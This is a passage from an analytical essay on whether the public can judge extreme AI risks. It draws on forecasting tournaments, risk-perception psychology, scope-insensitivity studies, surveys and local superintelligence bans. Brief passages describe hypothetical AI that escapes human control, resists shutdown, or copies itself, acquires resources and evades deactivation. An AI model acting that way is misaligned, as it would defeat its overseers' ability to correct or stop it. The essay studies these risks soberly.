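# Can the Public Competently Judge Catastrophic and Low-Probability AI Risks?

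## What would it mean to judge an extreme AI risk competently?

Some of the people who build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems believe that later versions could kill a large part of humanity or permanently escape human control. Whether to restrict AI for this reason is now a political question, and in a democracy such questions come before the lay public, meaning people without professional training in the hazard at issue, however well informed they are otherwise. Critics hold that public votes are a poor guide to such risks, because psychologists have found that people reason badly about huge losses and tiny probabilities. Defenders answer that experts reason badly about them too, or that lay judgments reflect values that a count of expected deaths leaves out.

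Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes deaths or loss of human control on a very large scale, with extinction as the extreme case. Forecasters need a more precise threshold. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which specialists and experienced forecasters estimated risks to humanity. For the tournament, the institute defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, or at least 800 million of 8 billion people. Its research director explains this definition in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024).

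An extreme AI catastrophe could happen in several ways. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, has warned that people may lose control of AI that improves itself, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Others worry about people using AI to make biological weapons. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe a possible war between great powers in the 2030s, fought with biological and nuclear weapons and made worse by automated ones, that kills at least 600 million people. Even this war would fall below the tournament's threshold if it killed 600 million.

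"Low-probability" is a contested description. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, Common Dreams reports. Karger describes a group of sceptical forecasters who put the risk by 2100 at 0.1%.

Opinion polls are one way public judgment enters policy. In September 2026, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely US voters about a bill to halt advanced AI development until a federal regulator exists, and to ban "superintelligent" AI that could surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut it down. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, with majority support among both Democrats and Republicans.

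On 3 November 2026, US voters decided 41 local measures on data centers, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. They favored limits in 40 of them, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026). Five of the measures were full bans. These votes show that people will use a ballot against AI's infrastructure. But the themes that National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* identifies are power demand, the size of the buildings, local say over projects and the pace of approvals, so the votes are very little evidence of how people judge the risk of extinction from AI.

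Elected representatives may also act on the public's behalf. The day after those referendums, the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 7–0 to ban superintelligence within the city. Dave Rollo, who wrote the ordinance, called the danger "an existential risk" and conceded that the city could not yet enforce the ban (Indiana Public Media, 2026, *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere*). The mayor vetoed it two weeks later, but the council could override her with six votes on 2 December (Askins, 2026, *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*). A developer can also ask members of the public to propose or rank the rules that an AI system follows in use, such as how cautiously it should treat questions about dangerous pathogens.

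### Four tasks inside one answer

A voter who tells a pollster that she supports a pause in AI development may think catastrophe is likely, or that it is very unlikely but too terrible to risk. She may also see little benefit in getting better AI sooner, or simply distrust the companies. These four reasons draw on different abilities, but the poll records them all as the same answer.

The most familiar way to judge an extreme risk is to estimate its probability. The estimate has to be for a stated event by a stated date, and the date can matter enormously. Karger describes a project in which 22 people, some sceptical and some concerned about AI, worked through their disagreement, most of which turned out to be about timing. The sceptics put the risk by 2100 at 0.1%, and the concerned group put it at 25%. When the question covered the next 1,000 years and a wider set of disasters, including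 a halving of the population with a large drop in wellbeing, the answers were 30% and 40%.

Weighing a loss is a separate task, which requires deciding how bad the outcome would be and by what measure. Fischhoff gives the example of coal mining in *Risk*, a guide he wrote for a committee of the US National Research Council. Over thirty years, as each miner came to produce more coal, accidental deaths per ton fell sharply while accidental deaths per employee rose slightly. A government that needs a fixed amount of coal has reason to use deaths per ton, a union leader has reason to use deaths per employee, and neither is mistaken. With AI, the choice of measures is even wider. One person counts only the people who would die, while another also counts the generations who would never live, or considers permanent subjection to machines a loss even if nobody dies.

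Fischhoff points out that, strictly speaking, people accept options rather than risks. Each option carries some risk along with benefits and drawbacks, and the best option need not be the one with the least risk. Two people can therefore agree on the probability and the loss but disagree about what is acceptable because they have different alternatives in mind. Bloomington may be an example. The mayor acknowledged that AI carries risks, but in Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026), she objected to the remedy, saying that the city's authority was unclear and that enforcement might mean monitoring private digital activity.

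Judging an AI risk competently also means choosing whom to trust, because few voters can check a technical claim about AI. Supporters of the Bloomington ban credited the testimony of expert witnesses, while Fred Cate, a law professor and cybersecurity fellow at Indiana University, called the ban "a pointless ordinance". A councillor had to decide what the witnesses and Cate were each expert in. Fischhoff notes that even the most accomplished scientist is a layperson on any part of a dispute outside her training.

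Skill at one of these tasks is weak evidence of skill at another. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, reports that when laypeople estimate the yearly deaths from various hazards, their figures are somewhat similar to the technical estimates. When the same people rate how "risky" the hazards are, their answers diverge from both the experts' ratings and their own death estimates, because they also consider factors such as the potential for catastrophe. Anyone who saw only the ratings would wrongly conclude that these people did not know the numbers. Similarly, a forecaster with an excellent record has no special knowledge of how much safety other people would trade for faster medical progress. Fischhoff suggests that members of the public are the experts on such trade-offs, though he adds that there is no all-purpose public or all-purpose expert.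 And a voter who cannot estimate a probability may still be good at recognizing who has been right before and who stands to gain from being believed.

Estimating a risk can never be perfectly separated from deciding how much risk is acceptable. A scientist who tests many chemicals on small samples will miss more of the dangerous ones, and raise fewer false alarms, than one who tests a few thoroughly. Choosing between these methods involves deciding which error is worse, even though the result looks like a plain measurement. It still helps to separate the two tasks where possible, and the Bloomington ordinance shows what happens otherwise. According to RedState's *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, repeal would require scientists to agree that the technology is safe to 99.9999% certainty and then more than 95% of registered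 voters to approve. Indiana Public Media reports that the council removed the 95% rule before the vote. Scientists would supply the probability, but the ceiling of one in a million is a decision about acceptable risk, and somebody would still have to choose the scientists.

### Expected loss

The usual way to combine a probability with a loss is to multiply them, so an event that has probability $p$ and would kill $N$ people has an expected loss of $p \times N$ deaths. A 1-in-1,000 chance of 8 billion deaths gives an expected loss of 8 million deaths. At Bloomington's one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 deaths.

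The sceptics in Karger's project also put the risk at one in a thousand. If every outcome they had in mind meant 8 billion deaths, even their estimate implied an expected loss of 8 million lives, and the concerned group's estimate of 25% implied 2 billion. This is why people in the field pay so much attention to small probabilities, and why small improvements in judgment look valuable. Karger and colleagues reckon that cutting the chance of losing a billion lives by 2.3 percentage points would save 23 million lives in expectation, although they call the estimates behind that figure guesswork.

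Expected loss is an average over possible futures. In the extinction example that average is 8 million deaths, but in each possible future either nobody dies or everybody does. Multiplying probability by deaths does not settle whether a society should treat that gamble as exactly as bad as the certain loss of 8 million people, and someone who thinks the gamble is worse has not made an arithmetic error. Fischhoff classes the decision to convert a possible catastrophe into expected yearly deaths, and add them to the routine toll, as a question of value.

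### Three tests, and why the best one fails

What would show that a person judges well? The obvious test is accuracy against outcomes, and the standard measure for probabilities is the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no event it is

$$(f - o)^2,$$

where $f$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Averaged over hundreds of forecasts, the score separates good forecasters from bad ones rather well. (Karger and colleagues use a version that is twice as large, which changes no ranking.)

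One person might put the chance of an AI catastrophe by some date at 2%, and another at one in a million, which is 20,000 times lower. The table gives their Brier scores and their logarithmic scores. A logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened (closer to zero is better).

| | Forecast of 2% | Forecast of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, no catastrophe | 0.0004 | 0.000000000001 |
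| Brier, catastrophe | 0.9604 | 0.999998 |
| Logarithmic, no catastrophe | −0.02 | −0.000001 |
| Logarithmic, catastrophe | −3.9 | −13.8 |

If the forecast date passes without a catastrophe, the 2% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0004 and the lower forecast gets almost 0. The difference is negligible, and it favours the lower forecast even if the true chance was 2%. Karger and colleagues recommend the logarithmic rule for extreme risks because it penalises false confidence far more heavily, with an infinite penalty for anyone who gave the event a probability of zero. But that penalty applies only if the catastrophe happens, and after an extinction nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

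Researchers can check probability forecasts of everyday events against many repeated cases. An event with a 2% chance needs about 150 independent trials before it has a 95% chance of happening at least once. Human extinction offers no such trials. Karger and colleagues propose instead scoring people on short-run events that may be early signs of the long-run danger, or having teams of accurate forecasters predict each other's median answer, which a researcher can check within days. They caution that the second kind of score is an imperfect proxy, since a team can predict another team's opinion perfectly when both are wrong.

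Two weaker tests remain. One checks consistency across equivalent questions: whether a person gives the same answer when only the wording changes, and whether her answers fit together. Someone who puts AI catastrophe at 3% by 2040 and 1% by 2050 has made a mistake, and we can tell without waiting for either date. Karger and colleagues think such checks are especially useful when outcomes are missing. But they catch only some errors, since a person who gives every danger a probability of zero would pass them.

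People are responsive to evidence if their judgments change when they should, in the right direction and by a sensible amount. The fair way to test this is to have them say beforehand how particular findings would change their estimates. One question in Karger's project was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and said that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, which is how a responsive judge behaves. Yet after 50 to 100 hours of work, the sceptics and the more concerned group had barely converged, and they expected even the best short-term question to close only about one point of the 25-point gap between them. The test can identify people whom no evidence would move, but it could not show which of these groups was right.

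Half of the tasks can be judged only by these weaker tests, because no later event will reveal how much weight a lost future should get or how much risk is acceptable. One can still check whether a voter's priorities stay the same when the question is reworded, and whether she would reconsider on learning that a pause would sacrifice more or less than she had supposed.

### The argument against public votes

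Decades before the present dispute Slovic and colleagues asked, of hazards in general, whether people would be better off letting technical experts make most of the important decisions. The case for saying yes about extreme AI risk rests on four premises:

1. People have certain biases: they neglect scale, misjudge small probabilities, follow vivid news, and fear what is dreaded and unfamiliar.
2. These biases bite hardest on extreme risks.
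3. Some other judge does better.
4. Where that judge and the public differ, the difference is an error by the public and not a difference of values.

The argument needs all four. Without the biases, there is no case against the public's judgment, but the biases alone do not show that the public errs toward alarm. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) cites work on flood plains, where people seem to treat recent floods as the worst they need to worry about. People who have never lived through an AI catastrophe might likewise fear one too little.

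If the biases were no worse for extreme risks than for road accidents, they would be a problem for voting in general and not for AI in particular. Yudkowsky believes they are worse. He writes that talk of extinction seems to trigger "a different mode of thinking", in which people who would never hurt a child say that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive. This is an observation about how people talk, and the claim needs experimental evidence.

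People often skip the premise about a better judge. It is comparative, so a poor estimate is still the one to use if every other is worse. The usual candidates are AI experts, meaning people who research, build or professionally study AI, and superforecasters, whom researchers select for their measured accuracy on short-range forecasts. Neither group has a track record on extinction, because a Brier score can only be calculated once outcomes are known. Slovic and colleagues also wondered whether experts run into the same difficulties as everyone else once they must go beyond hard evidence.

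Even if a better judge exists, the public may disagree with it because the public minds catastrophe more, or wants a say before others expose it to danger. Overruling the public would then replace one set of values with another rather than correct a mistake. The case for deferring to a better judge may also hold for one task and fail for another. Proof that superforecasters estimate probabilities better than voters do would be a reason to use their estimates, but not to let them decide how high a probability is too high.

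## How do dread and unfamiliarity shape what people call risky?

The charge that people fear whatever is dreaded and unfamiliar comes from research that Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein began in Oregon in the 1970s. In their method, which became known as the psychometric paradigm, people rate many hazards on many scales, and researchers then look for a few factors that underlie the ratings. The results support the charge about dread, which goes with high ratings of risk, but mostly not the charge about unfamiliarity.

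The work began as an answer to the engineer Chauncey Starr, who in 1969 tried to infer how much risk is acceptable from the risks society already tolerated. He assumed that trial and error had balanced the risks and benefits of old technologies. Fischhoff and colleagues instead asked people directly in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). Like Starr, their respondents accepted more risk where they saw more benefit. But the respondents did not think society had already found the right balance, according to *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985).

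### Ranking thirty hazards

For *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein chose 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns, X-rays, vaccinations and football. Their lay participants were fewer than a hundred people from Eugene, Oregon, drawn from college students, the League of Women Voters, and a business and professional club called the Active Club. The researchers compared them with 15 "experts" from around the country who worked professionally on risk assessment. This group included a lawyer and a geographer, so they were generalists in risk, not specialists in each hazard.

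Participants ranked the hazards by riskiness, gave the least risky one a score of 10, and scored the others relative to it, so a hazard that seemed twenty times as risky got 200. The students and the League members ranked nuclear power first, the Active Club ranked it eighth, and the experts ranked it 20th. The experts also rated surgery, swimming, X-rays and non-nuclear electric power as riskier than the lay groups did.

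The researchers found technical estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the 30 hazards. Experts' risk ratings matched these estimates so closely that they seemed to take "risky" to mean roughly "kills many people a year". Lay ratings matched them only loosely, and the gap between laypeople's risk ratings and their own death estimates was widest for nuclear power. The students and the League members estimated that it caused the fewest yearly deaths of any hazard on the list, yet rated it the riskiest.

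An average year may be the wrong year to ask about. The researchers also asked people how many times more deaths there would be in a disastrous year. Multiplying the two answers gives the toll each person expected in a disastrous year, so 20 deaths in an average year and 1,000 times as many in a disastrous one would mean 20,000. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, a large US government assessment, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and that the odds against it happening in the coming year were about two million to one.

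The benchmark that makes this look like a gross overestimate was unreliable. It counted only "prompt" deaths, which leave out later cancers, and *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that an official review found the study behind the benchmark had greatly understated its own uncertainty. People were also asked how bad a disastrous year would be, not how likely one was, so a person could answer 100,000 and still think such a year almost impossible. These figures are therefore evidence of how people picture a loss, but only weak evidence of how well they estimate a probability.

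The potential for catastrophe explained much or all of the gap between nuclear power's death toll and its perceived risk. It could not explain the risk ratings as a whole, because disasters play only a small part in most of the 30 hazards, such as power mowers.

### From nine scales to a map

To find what else mattered, the researchers had all four groups rate every hazard on nine characteristics:

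- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether its effects are immediate or delayed
- how well the people exposed to it understand it
- how well science understands it
- whether those exposed can control it
- whether it is new or familiar
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

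Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale. X-rays also involve radiation, but people saw them as more voluntary, more familiar, less catastrophic and less dreadful.

The nine scales overlap. People who thought that a risk was voluntary usually thought that it was controllable and well understood too. Factor analysis is a way to reduce this kind of overlap. The researcher averages each group's ratings, so that every hazard has one score per scale, and then works out how strongly each pair of scales correlates across the 30 hazards. The method then looks for weighted sums of the scales that preserve as much as possible of the variation between hazards. If $z_{jk}$ is the standardized average rating of hazard $j$ on scale $k$, the hazard's score on a factor is

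$$F_j = \sum_k w_k z_{jk},$$

where scales that move together get large weights on the same factor. Two factors were enough to represent the nine scales, and they looked the same for laypeople and experts.

Researchers name the factors after a computer calculates the weights. The dread factor combines ratings of how uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and unfairly distributed a hazard is. The unknown factor combines ratings of how new, unobservable, delayed in effect and poorly understood by science it is. These groupings come from later studies, which used more hazards and more scales. In the original nine-scale analysis, control and voluntariness were grouped with familiarity instead. The later studies also found a third factor, the number of people exposed.

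Slovic's *Perception of risk* (*Science*, 1987) made the two-factor picture famous. It maps 81 hazards, with dread increasing to the right and the unknown increasing upward. Nuclear reactor accidents and radioactive waste are at the upper right, and bicycles are at the lower left. Handguns are dreaded but well known, while microwave ovens are unfamiliar but not dreaded.

Slovic and colleagues found that the higher a hazard scores on the dread factor, the riskier laypeople say it is, the more they want its risks reduced, and the more they favour strict regulation. The unknown factor correlated little with their perception of risk. Experts' risk ratings were unrelated to either factor, even though the experts agreed with the public about which hazards were dreadful and which were poorly understood.

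Unfamiliarity matters more after something goes wrong. People judge an accident more serious if they take it as a warning of similar or worse ones. Slovic and colleagues call this signal potential, and found that it is associated with both dread and the unknown. One industry source claimed that public reaction to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant cost as much as $500 billion, though the accident may not have physically harmed any member of the public. An AI failure that hurts nobody could cause similar alarm. Whether that alarm would be excessive depends on how much the failure reveals about future systems, which can't be judged from the number of deaths.

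### Where does AI belong?

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to place AI on the map of dread and unfamiliarity, in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*. In April 2025 they surveyed 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology. The workers rated seven digital hazards for overall risk and on nine scales much like the original ones. The table gives the averages, on scales from 1 to 7.

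| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online credential theft | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI was easily the least familiar hazard, but only internet browsing had a lower risk rating. We would expect this from the older work if unfamiliarity does little to make a thing seem risky. Among individual workers, too, those who found AI more dreadful tended to rate it as riskier (a correlation of 0.47), while those who found it more unknown did not (−0.05). Carbone and colleagues place AI in the high-dread, high-unknown corner of their map, but both scores are only a little above the midpoint of 4, and AI ranked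 fourth out of seven on dread.

The comparison is also lopsided because the four hazards with risk ratings above 6 are all attacks, while people use generative AI and browse for their own purposes. The questionnaire defined generative AI as software that produces text, images or video, such as ChatGPT. One scale asked whether the consequences were fatal, but the workers were still judging a familiar kind of office tool, not a system that escapes human control.

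In *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society*, Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues (2024) instead mapped AI applications by social risk and social value. They began with 95 applications and kept the 25 that people in a pretest knew best and recognized as AI. Medical uses such as assisted surgery ranked as the riskiest. Choosing familiar applications makes sense for studying everyday technology, but it leaves out the future systems at issue in a debate about catastrophe.

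People may also fear AI for reasons that the older scales did not cover. Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. Participants rated how much each job requires eight traits, such as warmth, fairness and competence, and how far AI could ever display them, then rated their fear of AI in each job. Fear was greater where AI seemed to fall short of what the job requires. In the United States, for example, people expect warmth from a doctor but not from a manager, so an AI that seems competent but cold should be more worrying in a hospital than in an office.

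Dong and colleagues contrast this with nuclear power, which people fear for its catastrophic failures, and suggest that fear of a machine without the right human qualities may be specific to AI. A press release on idw, a German science news service, reports more fear in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and less in Japan, China and Turkey. None of this measures fear of catastrophe. A person could dislike the idea of an AI priest and think the idea of human extinction from AI is absurd, or the reverse.

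### A survey that did ask about catastrophe

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2024) surveyed a sample of 1,100 Germans that resembled the national population in age, gender and education. Each participant rated 15 of the researchers' 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, using one scale each for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness, and how positive or negative the prospect was overall. About 230 people rated each statement.

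Among the statements that describe catastrophe, "is misused by criminals" scored 68 for risk on a scale from −100 to +100, "determines warfare" scored 66, and "can no longer be controlled by humans" scored 57. "Destroys humanity" scored only 42, the same as a statement about AI deciding who gets an important loan. Of the other 70 statements, 27 scored higher, including one about AI conducting international diplomacy.

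Expected likelihood does not seem to explain the risk rating for extinction. On balance, participants did not expect AI to destroy humanity within ten years, but they thought it even less likely that AI would administer justice, and they gave that a risk score of 65. Across all 71 statements, expected likelihood had no significant relation to perceived risk. Perhaps people found extinction too fantastic to take seriously, or the question about personal risk made them think of harms that single them out. We can't tell which from the ratings, but they make it hard to claim that people automatically rate the most catastrophic outcome as the riskiest.

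The study's main finding was that perceived benefit predicted how positively people viewed each statement more strongly than perceived risk did. In a regression, benefit had a weight of 0.67 and risk a weight of −0.49, and together they accounted for 96.5% of the variation between statements. The research later appeared in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. In an interview with Dolan (2025), *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, Brauner said that developers who want acceptance may do better to show people benefits than to reduce risks, though he admitted that this was controversial.

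That is some evidence against the view that fear determines how the public judges AI. It is weak evidence about extreme risks, because most of the 71 statements describe ordinary uses, and nobody rated a combination such as better medicine with a small chance of extinction. People cared about control as well as usefulness. When Brauner and colleagues asked for the most important aim of AI governance, 45% chose human control and supervision, and 13% chose transparency, the next most popular answer.

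Brauner and colleagues also found that people rated the riskier prospects as less useful, which they call a cognitive bias. This pattern doesn't establish bias, because AI in the hands of criminals really is both riskier and less useful to most people than AI that improves their health, and an unbiased person would rate them that way.

How risky people rate a use of AI depends on the question and on the other items being rated. Participants in the Italian study of familiar AI rated medical applications the riskiest, but Germans gave AI medical diagnosis a risk score of 21, well below the average of 35. Of these four studies, only the German one asked about catastrophe, and it did not use the dread and unknown scales. Judging by the scales' definitions, an AI catastrophe would presumably score near nuclear accidents on the 1987 map, because it would be fatal, involuntary, uncontrollable and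 new. But these studies did not measure this, so they cannot show that the public dreads AI catastrophe the way it dreaded nuclear power.

### Does the paradigm explain anything?

*Rating the Risks* reports that the risk ratings of the students and League members could be predicted almost perfectly from dread, lethality and their own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, argued that results like this are much less impressive than they sound, because the researchers averaged people's answers before looking for correlations.

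A made-up example shows how much averaging can do. Suppose that each person's rating of a hazard's risk is the sum of a part that everyone shares, with variance 1 across hazards, and a personal part with variance 4. Suppose that ratings of dread have the same shared part, plus an unrelated personal part that is just as large. For averages over $n$ people, the correlation between risk and dread is

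$$r = \frac{1}{1 + 4/n}.$$

In one person's ratings, the correlation $r$ between dread and risk is 0.2, so dread explains 4% of the variance in risk ratings. When the ratings of 100 people are averaged, $r$ is 0.96 and dread explains 92%. The correlation is higher because averaging cancels out personal differences, not because anyone's judgment has become more consistent.

The Italian data show a similar pattern. The seven average dread scores in the table have a correlation of about 0.75 with the seven average risk scores, so dread explains about 56% of the variance, although seven points are very few. Among individual workers rating a single hazard, the correlations run from 0.26 to 0.47, so dread explains only 7% to 22%. Sjöberg put the figure for individuals' ratings in general at around 20% to 25%.

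The reply is that the paradigm was meant to explain why people see nuclear power differently from X-rays, not why one person worries more than another, so averages are the right data. Michael Siegrist and colleagues later analysed ratings without averaging across respondents and still found the two familiar dimensions, along with real differences between people. I think this reply successfully defends the map of hazards, but it helps less with a vote on AI, where voters disagree about a single hazard. Dread accounts for 22% of the differences in how risky the Italian workers thought generative AI was, so something else must explain most of their disagreement.

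Sjöberg also objects that the scales partly restate what they are supposed to explain. On several dread scales, people judge whether a hazard is fatal, catastrophic or terrifying, so we learn little from finding that they give such hazards high risk ratings. He thinks these ratings mostly reflect how severe people think the consequences are, and that the emotion of dread adds little. He also found that adding a question about whether a technology tampers with nature, which the original list lacked, improved the predictions.

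In the 1979 data, the experts described the hazards much as the laypeople did, but their risk ratings were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics. If "dreadful" and "fatal" were just other words for "risky", the experts' ratings should have shown the same link as the laypeople's. This suggests that the link reflects how laypeople use the word "risky", though a sample of only 15 experts is not conclusive. The data don't settle whether that use is a mistake or reflects a reasonable value.

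The German study is more vulnerable to the same criticism. It measured benefit on a scale from useless to useful and overall value on a scale from negative to positive, and the average ratings on the two scales correlated at 0.90. Part of that 96.5% may come from asking people nearly the same question twice.

These correlations don't show which judgment comes first. Someone may call AI risky because it seems uncontrollable, or may already think it risky and therefore rate it as uncontrollable. To separate the two, a researcher would have to vary how controllable an AI system appears, keep everything else the same, and see whether the risk ratings change.

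## Does concern grow with the number of lives at stake?

Researchers can test whether concern grows with the size of a loss by describing the same disaster to several groups, changing only the number of victims, and comparing the answers. Economists did this with birds after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and the number made almost no difference. This is an example of scope insensitivity, in which concern or willingness to pay rises little or not at all as the number of victims grows. If people respond to human deaths the same way, a voter may worry about an AI disaster that kills thousands nearly as much as about one that kills everyone.

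### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, Exxon expected the authorities to claim damages for harm to wildlife that most Americans would never see. The authorities were likely to price that harm using contingent valuation, in which researchers ask people what they would pay for something that isn't sold in any market. Exxon hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute, a nonprofit, to test the method.

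Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked shoppers at two malls to state the most they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil that kill migrating waterfowl. Each shopper first read one figure for the number of birds the covers would save.

| Birds saved | Respondents | Average offer | Median offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
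| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

The average offer rose by 10% when the number of birds was 100 times as large, so the offer per bird fell from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent. Individual offers ranged from nothing to $1,550, so averages from groups this small could miss a modest difference. The data are consistent with a true rise of about $35 between the smallest and largest number of birds, but not with a rise anywhere near proportional.

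Exxon stood to gain if the method looked unreliable. But Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test, and Kevin Boyle, another member of the team, says the company had no influence on what they chose to study.

### Why the number drops out

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argue that when people judge a set of similar things, they often judge a typical member and neglect the size of the set. Whether people read about 20,000 or 200,000 birds, they picture one bird stuck in oil, feel bad about it, and choose a dollar amount based on that feeling.

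If the amount people say they would pay for a cause expresses a feeling, other expressions of that feeling should rank causes similarly. Kahneman and Ritov tested this on 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco museum, who assessed 37 public problems. Some said what they would pay, while others rated the problem's importance, their political support for a remedy, or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The rankings were very similar, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.87. This is good evidence that the amounts people state express attitudes, though it does not show that people ignore numbers.

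Kahneman and colleagues also describe a study of punitive damages in which people found a company's behaviour equally outrageous whether the harm was mild or severe, but wanted harsher punishment when it was severe. So people can take the size of a harm into account, but whether they do depends partly on what the researcher asks.

Psychic numbing is a bleaker explanation because it allows concern to fall as the death toll rises, whereas concern should stay level if people react to a single mental image. In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, Slovic (2007) observes that people who would go to great lengths to rescue one victim often become indifferent when that victim is "one of many". He argues that death tolls stir no feeling, and that without feeling people don't act. Slovic was writing about genocide, and he concluded that societies cannot rely on moral feelings alone and need laws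 and institutions that enforce a response.

### A curve that flattens

Concern may also rise with the number of deaths, only more and more slowly. A simple way to write this is

$$C(N) = N^a, \qquad 0 < a < 1,$$

where $N$ is the number of deaths and $a$ sets how quickly the curve flattens. Compare a disaster that kills a thousand people with one that kills all 8 billion. The second kills 8 million times as many, so it causes $8{,}000{,}000^a$ times as much concern. The last column of the table gives the chance of extinction that would concern a person exactly as much as a thousand certain deaths, if she multiplies concern by probability.

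| Exponent $a$ | Concern about 8 billion deaths, relative to 1,000 | Equally concerning chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (proportional) | 8,000,000 times | 1 in 8 million |
| 0.5 | 2,828 times | 0.035% |
| 0.3 | 118 times | 0.85% |
| 0.1 | 4.9 times | 20% |
| 0.02 | 1.4 times | 73% |

With an exponent of 0.3, concern doubles with each tenfold increase in deaths. Someone whose concern grows at this rate and who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1%, as the sceptical forecasters in Karger's project did, would care more about a thousand certain deaths than about the risk of extinction, even though the expected number of deaths from extinction is 8,000 times as large. Many people would nonetheless consider this rate of growth sensible.

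The last row uses roughly the exponent that fits the bird offers. That exponent may not apply to human lives, and the table only illustrates how much a gentle-looking curve can reduce the weight given to an enormous loss. In *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, a study of gambles with a chance of extinction, Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024) note that standard models of choice also have a curve that flattens as losses grow.

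### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

These curves cover only deaths, but extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, and predicted that most people would disagree.

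Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They report surveying 2,507 people from the British public, the US public and students in Britain. They first asked 183 Americans about extinction on its own, and 78% called it bad. On scales from 1 to 7, the average answer was 6.0 on how strongly humanity needs to prevent extinction, and 5.4 on whether funding that work matters more than funding areas such as education and health care.

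The researchers replaced Parfit's wars with unspecified catastrophes that kill 80% or 100% of the world's population, choosing 80% to make recovery more plausible. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as best and 100% dying as worst. The researchers asked only these participants whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. In the British sample, just 23% of them chose the second difference, which is what the researchers mean by finding extinction "uniquely bad".

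Other participants saw one of four changed versions of the question. In the first, the victims were zebras. In the second, the catastrophe sterilized people without killing anyone. The third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, including that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future. In the fourth, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table shows how many participants found extinction uniquely bad.

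| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Every change raised the share, although the rise for sterility in the US sample was not quite statistically significant. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term.

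The majority answer is not itself an example of scope insensitivity. The step from no catastrophe to the smaller one costs 6.4 billion lives, and the step from there to extinction costs another 1.6 billion. Someone who counts every death equally should therefore say that the first difference is four times as great. To say the opposite, she must also give the lost future some value $F$, measured in present lives, such that

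$$1.6\text{ billion} + F > 6.4\text{ billion},$$

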